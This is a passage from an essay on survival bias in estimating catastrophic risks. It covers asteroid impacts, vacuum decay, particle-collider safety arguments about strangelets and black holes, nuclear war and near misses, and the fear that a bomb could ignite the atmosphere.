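Bottke and colleagues traced these impacts to the breakup of an asteroid at least 100 to 200 kilometres across. They simulated the paths of its fragments and found that the shower could account for the lunar craters. About 20 asteroids hit Earth for every one of similar size that hits the Moon. They estimated that about five fragments larger than five kilometres across hit Earth. The largest was about eight kilometres across, not much smaller than the body that made the Chicxulub crater. Erosion has almost certainly destroyed the craters these fragments made.

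The ratio of 20 to 1 applies to bodies that move like today's near-Earth asteroids, whose paths Earth's gravity bends inwards. *Gravitational Scattering of Oort Cloud Objects by Dark Matter* (2026) considers comets that arrive at about 50 kilometres per second, too fast for gravity to matter much. For these comets, the ratio is that of Earth's cross-section to the Moon's, or about 13 to 1. The paper uses lunar craters to check that a limit it derived from Earth's impact record was not a result of craters missing from that record.

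### What the Moon can show about survival bias

Erosion removes mostly old craters from Earth's record, while the anthropic shadow would remove large, recent ones. If Earth had far fewer large, recent craters than we would expect from the lunar record, even on ground that has hardly eroded, the anthropic shadow would be a plausible explanation.

Mazrouei and colleagues found no sign of survival bias in Earth's crater record. For craters at least 20 kilometres wide, the proportions of different sizes are very similar on Earth and the Moon. But most of these craters came from asteroids too small to threaten all life, so the two records should match whether or not the bias exists. A real test would need impacts large enough to kill everyone, and these are too rare for the Moon to have had many.

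The Moon provides only weak evidence about how often bodies 100 kilometres across hit Earth. None has hit the Moon in roughly the last billion years, since the largest crater from that period is Copernicus. But even at an average rate of three impacts per billion years, the Moon would have had a 5% chance of avoiding them all. That rate would correspond to 60 per billion years on Earth, or one every 17 million years. Someone who accepts four billion years of life on Earth as evidence can reach a limit about 80 times stricter, one every 1.3 billion years.

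Other planets also provide evidence, but their records have gaps too. *Asteroids Impacting the Solar System Planets and the Moon. II* (2026) explains that Mercury's craters can't give a present-day impact rate because they reflect a long history of impacts and resurfacing. For Mars, a method based only on seismic data gives 0.051 to 0.33 impacts per year and one that uses confirmed craters gives 0.023 to 0.16, but both rates cover only small impacts.

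The Moon and Earth are also hit by asteroids from the same population. If observers can evolve only in systems with few asteroids, every observer's moon will have had few impacts too, although the low impact rate would still be real for our solar system.

### Vacuum decay and the late formation of Earth

No outside record can help us estimate the risk of vacuum decay, because it would reach us without warning. Physicists can't simply calculate the rate either, because an undiscovered heavy particle could make decay arbitrarily fast while barely affecting anything we can measure at low energies (*Surviving in a Metastable de Sitter Space-Time*, 2015).

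Tegmark and Bostrom use Earth's formation date as evidence about how often vacuum decay occurs. If decay were frequent, most observers would live on planets that formed soon after the Big Bang, because few regions would survive long enough to produce observers later. Earth formed 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang, which is late enough to be evidence against frequent decay.

Let g(t) be the distribution of formation times for habitable planets if there were no decay, with t measured from the Big Bang. Let τ be the mean time between decays at a given place. A planet that forms at time t and needs a further time s to produce observers will have them only if its region survives for t + s. The chance of that is

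e^(−(t + s)/τ) = e^(−t/τ) × e^(−s/τ).

The factor e^(−s/τ) doesn't depend on when the planet formed, so it drops out when one rescales the probabilities to add up to one. The formation times that observers find are therefore distributed in proportion to

g(t) × e^(−t/τ).

Suppose equal numbers of planets form five and nine billion years after the Big Bang, and τ is one billion years. Each early planet is then about 55 (e⁴) times as likely as a late one to produce observers. Of the planets in each group that escape decay until they form, 1% last long enough for observers to evolve if that takes 4.6 billion years, and 37% do if it takes one billion. The ratio of early to late planets with observers is 55 to 1 either way, so we can use it without knowing how long evolution usually takes.

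Using a model of planet formation in the Milky Way, Tegmark and Bostrom calculated how often observers would find that their planet formed as late as Earth or later. If τ is 2.5 billion years, only 5% of observers would. The share drops to 1% at 1.6 billion years and 0.1% at 1.1 billion. These three values of τ are their lower limits at 95%, 99% and 99.9% confidence. They also applied the result to particle accelerators.

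The method assumes that the decay rate is constant and that the time needed for evolution doesn't depend on when a planet formed. It also applies only to permanent sterilization. *Life in the Cosmic Neighbourhood* (Barnes, Lewis and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes an "extinction", after which life could start again on the same planet, from a "razing", which leaves the planet uninhabitable. The limits on τ don't cover extinctions. They don't directly cover razings either, because a hazard that destroys only existing planets doesn't make a planet that forms late less likely to produce observers. For razings, Tegmark and Bostrom rely on evidence from other planets and old stars.

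They expected variations in the decay rate and in the density of matter to change the result by about 10%, and errors in the planet-formation model to change it by about 20%. The 20% estimate may have been too low.

### Whether newer planet counts change the limits

The planet data came from Lineweaver, Fenner and Gibson's *The Galactic Habitable Zone and the Age Distribution of Complex Life* (2004). Their model multiplies the rate of star formation by three probabilities: that a star has a suitable amount of heavy elements, that complex life has had enough time to evolve, and that it survives nearby supernovae. They assumed that complex life takes about four billion years to evolve, as it did on Earth. In this model, 75% of suitable stars are older than the Sun. Without the time requirement, the figure falls to 30%.

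A rough calculation shows how much the limit on τ depends on the share of planets that formed before Earth. Suppose formation times follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2.5 billion years. If 75% of planets formed before Earth, the average planet formed 7.4 billion years after the Big Bang. Multiplying the curve by e^(−t/τ), with times in billions of years, moves it earlier by 2.5²/τ, or 2.5 billion years if τ is 2.5 billion. About 5% of observers would then live on planets that formed as late as Earth or later, which matches the published limit. But if only 30% of planets formed before Earth, the 95% limit on τ drops to a little over one billion years.

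Tegmark and Bostrom therefore seem to have used the version that includes the four-billion-year requirement. If so, their planet data depended on an assumption about the speed of evolution that their formula was supposed to make unnecessary.

Later estimates largely remove this problem, because they don't require time for evolution and still find that most planets are older than Earth. *On The History and Future of Cosmic Planet Formation* (2015) concludes that the solar system formed after 80% of existing Earth-like planets. *Beyond the Drake Equation* gives 77% for temperate rocky planets near the Sun. *Terrestrial planets across space and time* (Zackrisson, Calissendorff and colleagues, 2016) puts the mean age of rocky planets in the local universe at seven to eight billion years, depending on the type of star. With 80% of planets older than Earth, the same bell curve gives a 95% limit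 of about three billion years, slightly stricter than the original.

The estimates differ partly because they make different assumptions about heavy elements. Lineweaver and colleagues assumed that rocky planets are more likely around stars rich in these elements, which lowers the estimated number around old stars. The 2015 paper found that requiring only a small minimum amount hardly changes the number of planets. The question remains open, and Barnes and colleagues still use one of Lineweaver's earlier formulas so readers can compare their results with previous work.

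Our past light cone includes distant planets as they were when their light set out, so many of them count as young. Zackrisson and colleagues find a mean age of only 1.7 billion years for planets counted in this way. *Semi-empirical Estimates of the Cosmic Planet Formation Rate* (Lapi, Boco and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the cone contains about 10¹⁸ habitable Earths, of which a few times 10¹⁷ are older than ours. This doesn't show that Earth is older than most habitable planets that exist today.

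Leaving out planets that have yet to form has little effect on the limit, even though Earth, according to the 2015 paper, formed before 92% of the similar planets the universe will ever produce. Frequent decay would destroy most regions before those later planets could form. If planets formed at a steady rate forever, starting two billion years after the Big Bang, the 95% limit would still be 2.4 billion years.

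### Using all 13.7 billion years

Thomas considers it unnecessary to reason from planet formation. Vacuum decay at any time since the Big Bang would have prevented Earth from forming or destroyed it, so we know that our region has lasted 13.7 billion years. The likelihood of this is e^(−13.7/τ), with τ in billions of years. It falls to 5% when τ is about 4.5 billion years.

His objection resembles the one he makes to the 2019 limits on human extinction. Tegmark and Bostrom assume that observers evolved and consider only what Earth's late formation adds. If τ were one billion years, a region would have about one chance in 890,000 of lasting until now, compared with one in four if τ were ten billion. Their calculation leaves out this difference. With it included, the probabilities of Earth's formation date and of the time evolution took are the same for every τ, so they cancel and one can do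 the calculation without a model of planet formation.

Thomas gives only the 95% limit, but the same formula supplies the others.

| Confidence | Limit on τ from Earth's late formation | Limit on τ from 13.7 billion years of survival |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 2.5 billion years | 4.5 billion years |
| 99% | 1.6 billion years | 3.0 billion years |
| 99.9% | 1.1 billion years | 2.0 billion years |

The choice between the two columns depends partly on one's theory of self-location. In a universe with very many regions, some observers will exist whatever the value of τ. Under SSA with a reference class of all observers, our existence is therefore no evidence about τ, and only our position among observers matters, as in Tegmark and Bostrom's method. Under SIA, it also matters that a higher τ produces more observers, which leads to Thomas's formula. Thomas derives the formula without SIA, from his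 principle about known chances.

Tegmark and Bostrom's method therefore suits someone who refuses to count survival as evidence, but that person must accept a model of planet formation and treat us as typical observers. Thomas's method requires neither assumption, and is more convincing to anyone who accepts his argument about Jack and Jill. In practice, the two methods give similar limits. At 99.9% confidence, the chance of decay in the next century is at most about one in 11 million by Tegmark and Bostrom's method and one in 20 million by Thomas's.

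Both methods assume a constant rate, which may be a more serious problem. If small bubbles of the lower vacuum appear at random throughout space, the chance that one reaches us depends on the volume of space it could have come from, which grows with time. Tegmark and Bostrom mention a version in which the chance of surviving until time t is e^(−(t/τ)⁴), and say that it makes their limit stricter. But this expression doesn't split into one factor for planet formation and another for evolution, so the time observers need to evolve no longer cancels.

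A growing rate also means that the past average understates the future danger. *Surviving in a Metastable de Sitter Space-Time* calculates that the decay rate will be about 56 times its past average once dark energy dominates the expansion of the universe. A past average of one decay in 4.5 billion years would allow a future rate of one in 80 million years. This correction is much larger than the difference between the two methods, but even at that rate the chance of decay in any one century would be about one in 800,000.

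## Judging experiments that nature has already carried out

A new particle accelerator has no safety record, but cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, have been hitting planets and stars for billions of years. If an accelerator's collisions could destroy the Earth, similar natural collisions should have destroyed something already, and astronomers can look for the damage. Physicists have used this argument to defend RHIC at Brookhaven, which collides gold nuclei, and the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN, which collides protons and sometimes lead nuclei.

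A natural collision is a fair substitute for an artificial one only if it is at least as energetic, can create the same products, and leaves them moving at a similar speed relative to similar surrounding matter. Anyone who refuses to count our own survival as evidence also needs an object whose destruction we would have survived. Each condition fails for at least one of the natural collisions that physicists have relied on.

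### The three fears

In 1999 a letter in *Scientific American* raised the possibility that RHIC would create black holes. According to *The Black Hole Case* (2009), the physicist Frank Wilczek replied that this was not credible, but that the collider might conceivably produce strangelets. He considered a strangelet disaster implausible, but the press was soon asking whether RHIC was safe. Brookhaven's director had Wilczek and three other physicists review the dangers. Their report, *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* (Jaffe, Busza and colleagues), put the strength of gravity in a RHIC collision at no more than 10⁻²² on a scale where 1 means that a black hole forms.

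That figure assumes that gravity follows its familiar law at very short distances. In theories with extra dimensions of space, gravity can be far stronger at those distances. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) notes that advances in string theory later undermined the assumptions behind Wilczek's reply. This is one reason to want evidence from nature as well as from theory.

A strangelet would be most dangerous if it had a negative charge. It would then attract a positively charged nucleus, absorb it and become positive, capture electrons until it was negative again, and attract another nucleus. Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, describe how this might reduce the whole Earth to a ball of strange matter about 100 metres in radius. A positive strangelet would surround itself with electrons and sit harmlessly in whatever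 solid it landed in.

Jaffe and colleagues think a disaster would require four unlikely things to be true. Strange matter would have to be stable in bulk, very small lumps of it, called strangelets, would have to last long enough to reach ordinary matter, the stable form would have to be negatively charged, and a collision would have to be able to make it. They find the last condition especially hard to believe, because the collisions are far hotter than a strangelet could withstand. In a model they regard as generous, the chance of making a suitable strangelet during RHIC's planned ten years is about 2 × 10⁻³⁵.

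### Vacuum decay and the trillion-to-one limit

The third fear, vacuum decay, has by far the largest number of natural counterparts. In 1983 Piet Hut and Martin Rees pointed out that vacuum decay anywhere in our past light cone (the region of space and time from which light could have reached us by now) would already have destroyed us, so they counted every suitable collision in that region. Jaffe and colleagues updated the count to about 10⁴⁷ collisions between iron nuclei at RHIC's energy, compared with 2 × 10¹¹ gold collisions planned for RHIC. Dividing the planned number by the natural number gives an upper limit of about 2 × 10⁻³⁶ on the chance that RHIC triggers vacuum decay.

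Gold-like nuclei are about 100,000 times rarer than iron in cosmic rays, so collisions between two of them are ten billion times rarer. Counting only these collisions weakens the limit to 2 × 10⁻²⁶, which is still tiny. The speed and surroundings of the collision products hardly matter for vacuum decay, since a bubble of new vacuum would spread the same way wherever it started.

But the surviving object in this argument is our own region of the universe, and its survival is completely tied to ours. Someone who holds that we could not have observed anything else will learn nothing from the 10⁴⁷ collisions. Tegmark and Bostrom wrote for this reader. From the late formation of the Earth, they concluded that natural catastrophes of this kind happen at most about once in a billion years. They then assumed that natural events trigger such catastrophes at least 1,000 times as often as accelerators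 would. The annual risk from accelerators is therefore at most

(1/10⁹) × (1/10³) = 10⁻¹²,

or one in a trillion. (Their printed formula, 1/10³ × 10⁹, literally gives a million. The second exponent should be −9.)

They credit the factor of 1,000 to the Brookhaven review, though it doesn't appear in the revised version. For vacuum decay, the factor is extremely cautious. Even if only gold-like nuclei count, there have been 10³⁷ natural collisions in 13.7 billion years, an average of about 7 × 10²⁶ a year, compared with 2 × 10¹⁰ a year at RHIC. Using this ratio instead of 1,000 lowers the limit to about 3 × 10⁻²⁶ a year. So even people who refuse to count our survival as evidence have little reason to worry that an accelerator will trigger vacuum decay. For strangelets, the factor of 1,000 is much harder to defend.

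### What the Moon's survival is worth

The Moon has no atmosphere, so cosmic rays strike its iron-rich surface directly. If one of these impacts had made a dangerous strangelet that stopped there, the Moon would now be a lump of strange matter. Jaffe and colleagues counted the impacts in four ways. They also allowed for strangelets breaking up on entering the rock, and in their most cautious version only one in a million survives.

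| Lunar collisions counted | Number in 5 billion years | After allowing for break-up | Limit on a disaster in RHIC's ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iron on iron, energy of earlier accelerators | 10²⁸ | 10²² | 1 in 50 billion |
| Gold-like nuclei on iron, energy of earlier accelerators | 10²³ | 10¹⁷ | 1 in 500,000 |
| Iron on iron, RHIC's energy | 2 × 10²² | 2 × 10¹⁶ | 1 in 100,000 |
| Gold-like nuclei on iron, RHIC's energy | 2 × 10¹⁷ | 2 × 10¹¹ | None |

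They take the first row most seriously because they expect strangelets to form more easily at lower energies and think iron is a reasonable substitute for gold. If they are wrong about the energy, the limit becomes 500,000 times weaker, and if they are also wrong about iron, there is no limit. In the last row, the Moon has had only as many relevant collisions in five billion years as RHIC would produce in ten years. Natural triggers on the Moon would then be 500 million times rarer than artificial ones, and the assumption behind the trillion-to-one limit would be false for strangelets.

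Dar and colleagues noticed that the comparison with the Moon could fail because strangelets made there might move much faster than those made at RHIC. RHIC's beams collide head on, so a strangelet could emerge almost at rest and drift into the wall of the building. On the Moon only the cosmic ray is moving, so a strangelet at rest relative to the colliding pair would hit the rock at nearly the speed of light and break apart. If strangelets form only in this way, the Moon could have survived any number of collisions that would be deadly at RHIC. Jaffe and colleagues called this assumption "bizarre". Kent (2000), in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, replied that the lunar limits can fail even without it, because perhaps only collisions between two gold-like nuclei make dangerous strangelets in any number.

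Our own survival also depends on the Moon's more than it seems to. Dar and colleagues expect the conversion to strange matter to release several million electronvolts per proton or neutron. At three million electronvolts each, the Moon would release about 2 × 10³⁷ joules. If this happened quickly, the energy reaching the Earth would be several times what is needed to pull the planet apart. People could have survived to notice the change only if the conversion had been very slow. The Moon's survival is therefore good evidence for those who accept ordinary updating, but it doesn't fully answer the worry about selection effects.

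### Collisions in open space

To avoid the problem with speed, Dar and colleagues looked for natural collisions that resemble those in a collider. Cosmic rays occasionally hit each other head on with nearly equal energy, and any strangelets they made could be slow. Gas would stop these strangelets, which would end up in new stars and consume them.

Let p be the chance that one RHIC collision makes a slow strangelet. By one estimate, based on the density of heavy cosmic rays, ten billion years of collisions would leave 10⁻⁴¹ × p strangelets in each cubic centimetre of a galaxy. A star like the Sun forms from about 10⁵⁷ cubic centimetres of gas, so it would contain about 10¹⁶ × p strangelets. A typical galaxy has 25 billion stars, and strangelets would destroy about 2.5 × 10¹⁶ × p of them each year. Astronomers see fewer than five supernovae per galaxy in 1,000 years. If explosions caused by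 strangelets are at most half as common as that, p must be below 10⁻¹⁹. Multiplying by RHIC's 2 × 10¹¹ collisions over ten years limits the chance that it makes a slow strangelet in that time to 2 × 10⁻⁸, or one in 50 million.

This evidence is free of the selection effect, because stars in other galaxies could explode without harming us. It also avoids the problem with speed. Jaffe and colleagues thought that more realistic assumptions about energy and iron would tighten the limit to about 10⁻²¹. But a strangelet at RHIC would meet solid matter almost at once, while one in space would have to last until a star formed. Kent noted that a strangelet with a lifetime between a millionth of a second and a million years could destroy the Earth but almost never reach a star. Or a strangelet might react with the hydrogen in space to form something harmless, but grow when it met the heavier nuclei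 in a building.

Kent also questioned whether positively charged strangelets are safe everywhere. Inside the Sun, pressure could force nuclei into a strangelet despite the electrical repulsion. He thought laboratories should take care with contaminated detector parts, since people send spacecraft towards the Sun. The Moon's survival is not evidence against this danger, because positively charged strangelets would not have harmed it.

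None of these objections makes a disaster likely. Jaffe and colleagues stressed that a loophole in the cosmic-ray evidence doesn't make strangelets easier to produce, and Kent was deliberately playing devil's advocate. But he showed that limits this small mean little unless the assumptions behind them are almost certainly true.

### How small a risk is small enough

Dar and colleagues concluded from their limit that it would be safe to run RHIC for 500 million years. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, pointed out that this is a mistake. If p were at its limit, the expected number of disasters in that time would be one, and the Earth would have about a 63% chance of being destroyed. The first version of the Brookhaven review contained a similar mistake, describing a limit of about one in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". The reviewers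 removed such remarks after criticism from Kent, and in the revised version they don't try to decide how much risk is acceptable.

Kent proposed multiplying each limit on the risk by the number of people who would die. With six billion people alive, a risk of 2 × 10⁻⁸ means 120 expected deaths, and the weakest lunar limit, one in 100,000, means 60,000. He doubted that any government would approve a physics experiment that was certain to kill 120 people. He argued that risking everyone's life for the same number of expected deaths is at least as bad. His reasons were that people are normally averse to risk, and that losing a whole population is at least as bad, per person, as losing one member of it.

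He then compared the limits with British rules for nuclear waste, which cap the yearly risk of an accident that would kill about five people at one in a million. The same standard requires the yearly risk of an accident that would kill everyone on Earth to be far below 10⁻¹⁵. Counting the people who might live during the next billion years would lower the acceptable risk to 10⁻²².

Álvaro De Rújula, who led a CERN panel on the question, called it absurd to multiply the probability of catastrophe by the world's population. Others at CERN and Brookhaven discussed an "asteroid test", under which an artificial risk is acceptable if it is smaller than the natural risk of extinction from a large asteroid impact, roughly one in a billion a year. Kent answered that a natural danger does not justify adding an avoidable one. An industry that killed 10,000 unwilling people a year could hardly justify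 the deaths by pointing out that far more people die of natural causes.

The trillion-to-one limit easily passes the asteroid test and corresponds to 0.006 expected deaths a year. But it is 1,000 times too high for the standard based on nuclear waste. Kent accepts that the benefits of research might justify a small risk, but someone would then have to argue this openly instead of calling the risk negligible. He also stresses that all these figures are upper limits, and that the true risk is zero if current physics is right.

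In a note added in 2015, Kent pointed out that the lunar limits are weak even on their own assumptions. Jaffe and colleagues set them at the level where the expected number of dangerous strangelets on the Moon is one. The Moon would still have a 37% chance (e⁻¹) of surviving at that level, so its survival is only weak evidence against a risk of that size. If we rule out only risks that give the Moon less than a 5% chance of surviving, the limits are three times weaker. If we lower that cutoff to one in a million, which Snyder-Beattie and colleagues used for human extinction, a limit of one in 100,000 weakens to about one in 7,000.

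### Black holes, white dwarfs and neutron stars

The LHC gives each colliding pair of protons up to 14 teraelectronvolts (TeV), which is also the energy available when a cosmic ray of 10¹⁷ electronvolts hits a proton at rest. *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008) estimates that more than 3 × 10²² such rays have struck the Earth, equivalent to about 100,000 complete LHC research programmes. The Sun, with 10,000 times the surface area, has undergone the equivalent of about a billion programmes, and all the stars in the visible universe about 10³¹. Our existence required the Earth and the Sun to survive these collisions, but it did not require most of the other stars to survive them.

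Speed is again the difficulty, because a black hole made by a cosmic ray would leave the collision at nearly the speed of light, while some made by the LHC might be slow enough for the Earth's gravity to hold them. Giddings and Mangano (2008), in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, calculated which black holes ordinary matter could stop. An electrically charged one would lose energy steadily as it passed through rock. The Earth would stop one with a mass of up to about 7 TeV, and the Sun would stop one of well over 100 TeV. A neutral black hole would hit something only about once on its way through the Earth and then fly off into space. The Sun couldn't stop it either, so the survival of the Earth and the Sun isn't evidence that slow, neutral black holes are harmless.

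Physicists have strong reasons to think that no stable, neutral microscopic black hole exists. According to Stephen Hawking's widely accepted theory, a microscopic black hole should evaporate in about 10⁻²⁷ seconds. To be both stable and neutral, it would have to lose its charge through one quantum process without evaporating through another that depends on very similar principles. Giddings and Mangano knew of no consistent theory that permits this, but they examined the possibility anyway.

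White dwarfs and neutron stars could both stop a neutral black hole. A white dwarf is the remains of an ordinary star, with roughly the Sun's mass packed into a body the size of the Earth, and a neutron star is denser still. The danger depends on the distance at which gravity changes from the strong form that extra dimensions would produce to its familiar law. If this distance is below about 200 ångströms (an atom is one or two ångströms across), a black hole trapped in the Earth would take longer to grow than the Sun will last. If it is above about 15 ångströms, black holes made by cosmic rays would have destroyed dense stars known to be at least a billion years old. The two ranges overlap, so whatever the distance is, such black holes would either be harmless to the Earth or have already destroyed stars that we still see.

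Giddings and Mangano assumed the fastest possible growth inside the Earth and the slowest possible growth inside a star. They also assumed that cosmic rays are mostly heavy nuclei, which would make fewer black holes than protons of the same total energy would, and allowed for the magnetic fields that shield dense stars. These stars are unlike the Earth, so the argument depends on a calculation of how black holes grow in different kinds of matter. An advantage of using these stars is that they could have exploded without killing us, and Ellis and colleagues note that the explosions would have been highly visible.

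For strangelets, Dar and colleagues had warned that the safety margin they derived from supernovae would be about 53,000 times smaller for lead collisions at the LHC, because natural collisions of that energy are rarer. Ellis and colleagues instead used several years of results from RHIC, where the particles produced matched those expected from a furnace at 1.6 trillion degrees. The LHC's collisions would be at least as hot and have a lower net density of protons and neutrons to form a strangelet, so the LHC should be even less likely to make one. Collisions between copper nuclei, which are close to iron in size, fitted the same model. This supports the earlier use of iron as a substitute for gold, although the evidence came from running RHIC, the machine whose safety had been in doubt.

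Physicists have since proposed a 100 TeV collider. Sokolov and Pshirkov (2016), in *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production at future 100 TeV collider*, repeated the analysis of white dwarfs and neutron stars for this machine and added natural sources of black holes that earlier studies had left out. They ruled out the production of stable charged black holes. Vacuum decay is less of a concern, since Jaffe and colleagues report that Hut and Rees found enough natural proton collisions to cover energies up to 100 million TeV.

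The comparison with planets and stars gets harder as colliders become more powerful. The cosmic-ray energy needed to match a collider rises with the square of the collider's energy, so matching a 100 TeV machine takes rays about 50 times as energetic as matching the LHC does, and these are much rarer. The most energetic rays recorded, at around 10²⁰ electronvolts, correspond to a collider of roughly 400 TeV. For a machine more powerful than that, the survival of planets and stars under cosmic rays would no longer be direct evidence of safety.

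## Judging technologies with no natural counterpart

Cosmic rays provide billions of years of evidence about colliders, but nuclear arsenals, engineered microbes and AI systems have no such record. An analyst can estimate the risk from one of these technologies using its short history, near misses, calculations of how a disaster would happen, and expert opinion.

### 81 years with nuclear weapons

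Humans have lived with nuclear weapons for 81 years, since 1945. If the risk of extinction from them were 1% a year, the chance of surviving this long would be 0.99⁸¹, or 44%. At 0.1% a year, it would be 92%, only about 2.1 times as high. Someone who considered the two rates equally likely in 1945 should now be 68% confident in the lower one, and would need about 330 years of survival to reach odds of 20 to 1. The difference matters because a risk of 1% a year means a 63% chance of extinction within a century, compared with about 10% at the lower rate.

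The record is stronger evidence against very high rates. At 10% a year, the chance of surviving 81 years would be about one in 5,000.

Statisticians have several standard methods for estimating the chance of failure after n trials without one. If each year is a trial, they give different results:

| Method | Formula | Result for n = 81 |
|---|---|---|
| Laplace's rule | 1/(n + 2) | 1.2% a year |
| Jeffreys estimate | 0.5/(n + 1) | 0.6% a year |
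| Rule used by Baum | 1/(3n) | 0.4% a year |
| 95% upper limit | about 3/n | 3.7% a year |

Laplace's rule gives the average estimate of someone who considered every chance from 0 to 1 equally probable beforehand. The Jeffreys estimate is based on a starting distribution with more of the probability near 0 and 1. The last row gives the rate at which 81 safe years would have a 5% chance of occurring. This is about 3/n because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3.

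None of these methods is an obvious choice for extinction. Someone who started by giving equal probability to every tenfold range of annual risk, from one in 100 million up to 1, would now estimate 0.09% a year, about a thirteenth of the estimate from Laplace's rule. The estimate from Laplace's rule also depends on the length of a trial. If all 81 years count as one trial, the rule gives a 1/3 chance of extinction in the next 81 years, or about 0.5% a year.

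The choice of prior therefore matters more here than any selection effect. It matters even more to someone who refuses to count survival as evidence, because that person discards the odds of 2.1 to 1 between the two rates and has only the prior left. Survival bias hardly affects estimates of the risk of nuclear war, as opposed to extinction. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues suppose, for illustration, that 0.1% of nuclear wars would kill everyone. Q is then 0.999, and correcting for the bias would raise an estimate of 1.2% a year for nuclear war to 1.2012% at most.

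### What near misses add

A near miss is an incident that could have become a disaster but didn't, such as a false warning of a missile attack. People can study it afterwards, which they can't do with an event that kills everyone. Near misses also seem to provide more data than a count of zero wars.

Counting near misses barely changes the estimated risk of nuclear war. There has been no nuclear war since 1945, so Laplace's rule gives 1.2% a year for war as well as for extinction. Suppose historians agree on ten near misses since then. None led to war, so the rule gives a 1/12 chance that the next one will. At 10/81 near misses a year, the risk of war is 1.0% a year. With 20 near misses, it would be 1.1%. A longer list means that incidents happen more often, but also that each one was probably less dangerous, and the two effects nearly cancel.

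Near misses are more informative if someone can judge how close each came to disaster. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, President John F. Kennedy reportedly put the odds of nuclear war between one in three and even. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues combine this with their figure of 0.1% for the chance that a nuclear war would kill everyone. The lower odds give an extinction risk of about one in 3,000 for that year, which is more than four times their limit of 1 in 14,000 on the yearly risk of natural extinction and more than 250 times their tightest limit, 1 in 870,000. They conclude that human-made risks are probably greater than natural ones.

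However, this compares one exceptional year with a long-run average. If 1962 had been the only dangerous year since 1945, the average risk would be about 1 in 243,000 a year, which is well below the first limit but still 3.6 times the second. The 0.1% is an assumption, and Kennedy's odds were one participant's judgement, which nobody can test.

Such judgements can look implausible when several are combined. The online discussion *Nuclear war anthropics* concerns a commentator who would have put the chance of war at about 25% in many of the known near misses. She noticed how quickly these chances added up and began to doubt her ability to estimate them. If ten incidents had each had a 25% chance of causing a war, the chance of avoiding war every time would be 5.6%. If each had a 2.5% chance, it would be 78%. The absence of war therefore favours the 2.5% estimate over the 25% estimate by about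 14 to 1.

Another explanation is that each incident really was that dangerous and we live in one of the lucky histories, since no one is left in the others to ask about theirs. But if a nuclear war would leave many survivors, they could ask about their history too. One participant in the discussion agreed that this makes the explanation less appealing. If Thomas is right, the 14 to 1 odds would hold even if any nuclear war were certain to kill everyone.

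The known near misses are also subject to ordinary selection bias. Governments keep some incidents secret, and writers tend to choose the most frightening of the rest. A country that reports its accidents carefully will look more dangerous than one that hides them. Even a well-documented false alarm is open to interpretation, because it is evidence both that warning systems fail and that officers check a warning before acting on it.

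### Whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere

Another approach is to work out how a disaster would happen. This doesn't require a record of past disasters, so survival can't bias it. During the Second World War, the physicist Edward Teller worried that the heat of a fission bomb might start a runaway fusion reaction in the air. According to Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, he took the problem to colleagues including Hans Bethe, who headed the theoretical division of the Manhattan Project. They found persuasive reasons it couldn't happen. James Conant, one of the project's leaders, still briefly thought it had happened when the first bomb test lit up the sky in July 1945.

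A year later, Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the argument in *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*, a report that Los Alamos National Laboratory has since released. Most of the air is nitrogen, and two nitrogen nuclei can react and release energy if they collide hard enough. The reaction could spread only if it heated each new region faster than the region lost energy. Most of the loss would come from electrons, which take energy from the nuclei and radiate it away. This radiation would escape because air is so transparent to it. The physicists therefore calculated the rates of energy gain and loss at different temperatures to see whether the gain could ever exceed the loss.

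"Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" deliberately exaggerates the danger where quantities were uncertain. Nobody had measured how often colliding nitrogen nuclei react, so the paper assumes that every direct hit at high energy causes a reaction. It also assumes that each reaction releases 17.7 million electronvolts and that all of this energy stays where the reaction happens. It considers hydrogen too, because intense heating over the oceans could fill the air with steam, which contains hydrogen.

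Even with these assumptions, the losses were always greater than the gains, although the margin narrowed at extreme temperatures. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes the physicists' conclusion that only bombs with a volume of more than 1,000 cubic metres, far larger than any under consideration, could produce such temperatures. Radiation escaping such a large mass of hot air would also collide with the electrons and take still more energy from them.

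The physicists sounded less certain at the end of their report. They left open a distant probability that a more complicated kind of burning could sustain itself. They added that even a reaction that stopped within a few hundred metres might contaminate the atmosphere on a catastrophic scale. They called for further work because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

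Exaggerating the danger protects against errors in the quantities an estimate includes, but not against leaving out a process altogether. In the Castle Bravo test of 1 March 1954, the United States detonated a hydrogen bomb in the Marshall Islands. Its designers had predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but the yield was 15. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) explain in *Probing the Improbable* that the designers understood the underlying theory but had neglected the contribution of one ingredient, lithium-7, which turned out to supply most of the energy. Fallout spread over parts of the islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one fisherman died.

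Castle Bravo is a useful warning because its designers were experts in a mature science and knew that the stakes were high. But it doesn't show that the 1946 argument was wrong. In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, physicists at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, calculated what a runaway reaction would require and found that neither the air nor the oceans could sustain one. The oceans would need about 20 times as much deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, and a 20-million-megaton bomb to start the reaction.

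### When the safety argument may be wrong

Ord and colleagues propose a way to include possible mistakes in a risk estimate. Let X be the catastrophe and A the claim that the argument for safety is sound. The experts who write a safety report estimate P(X | A), the probability of catastrophe if their argument is sound. The probability we need for a decision is

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

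Suppose a report estimates the risk at one in a trillion, the limit that Tegmark and Bostrom calculated for accelerators. Suppose also that its argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, and that the risk would be one in a million if it were. The case where the argument is right contributes about one in a trillion to the overall risk, and the case where it is wrong contributes 1/1,000 × 1/1,000,000, or one in a billion. The overall risk is therefore about one in a billion, 1,000 times the calculated figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake.

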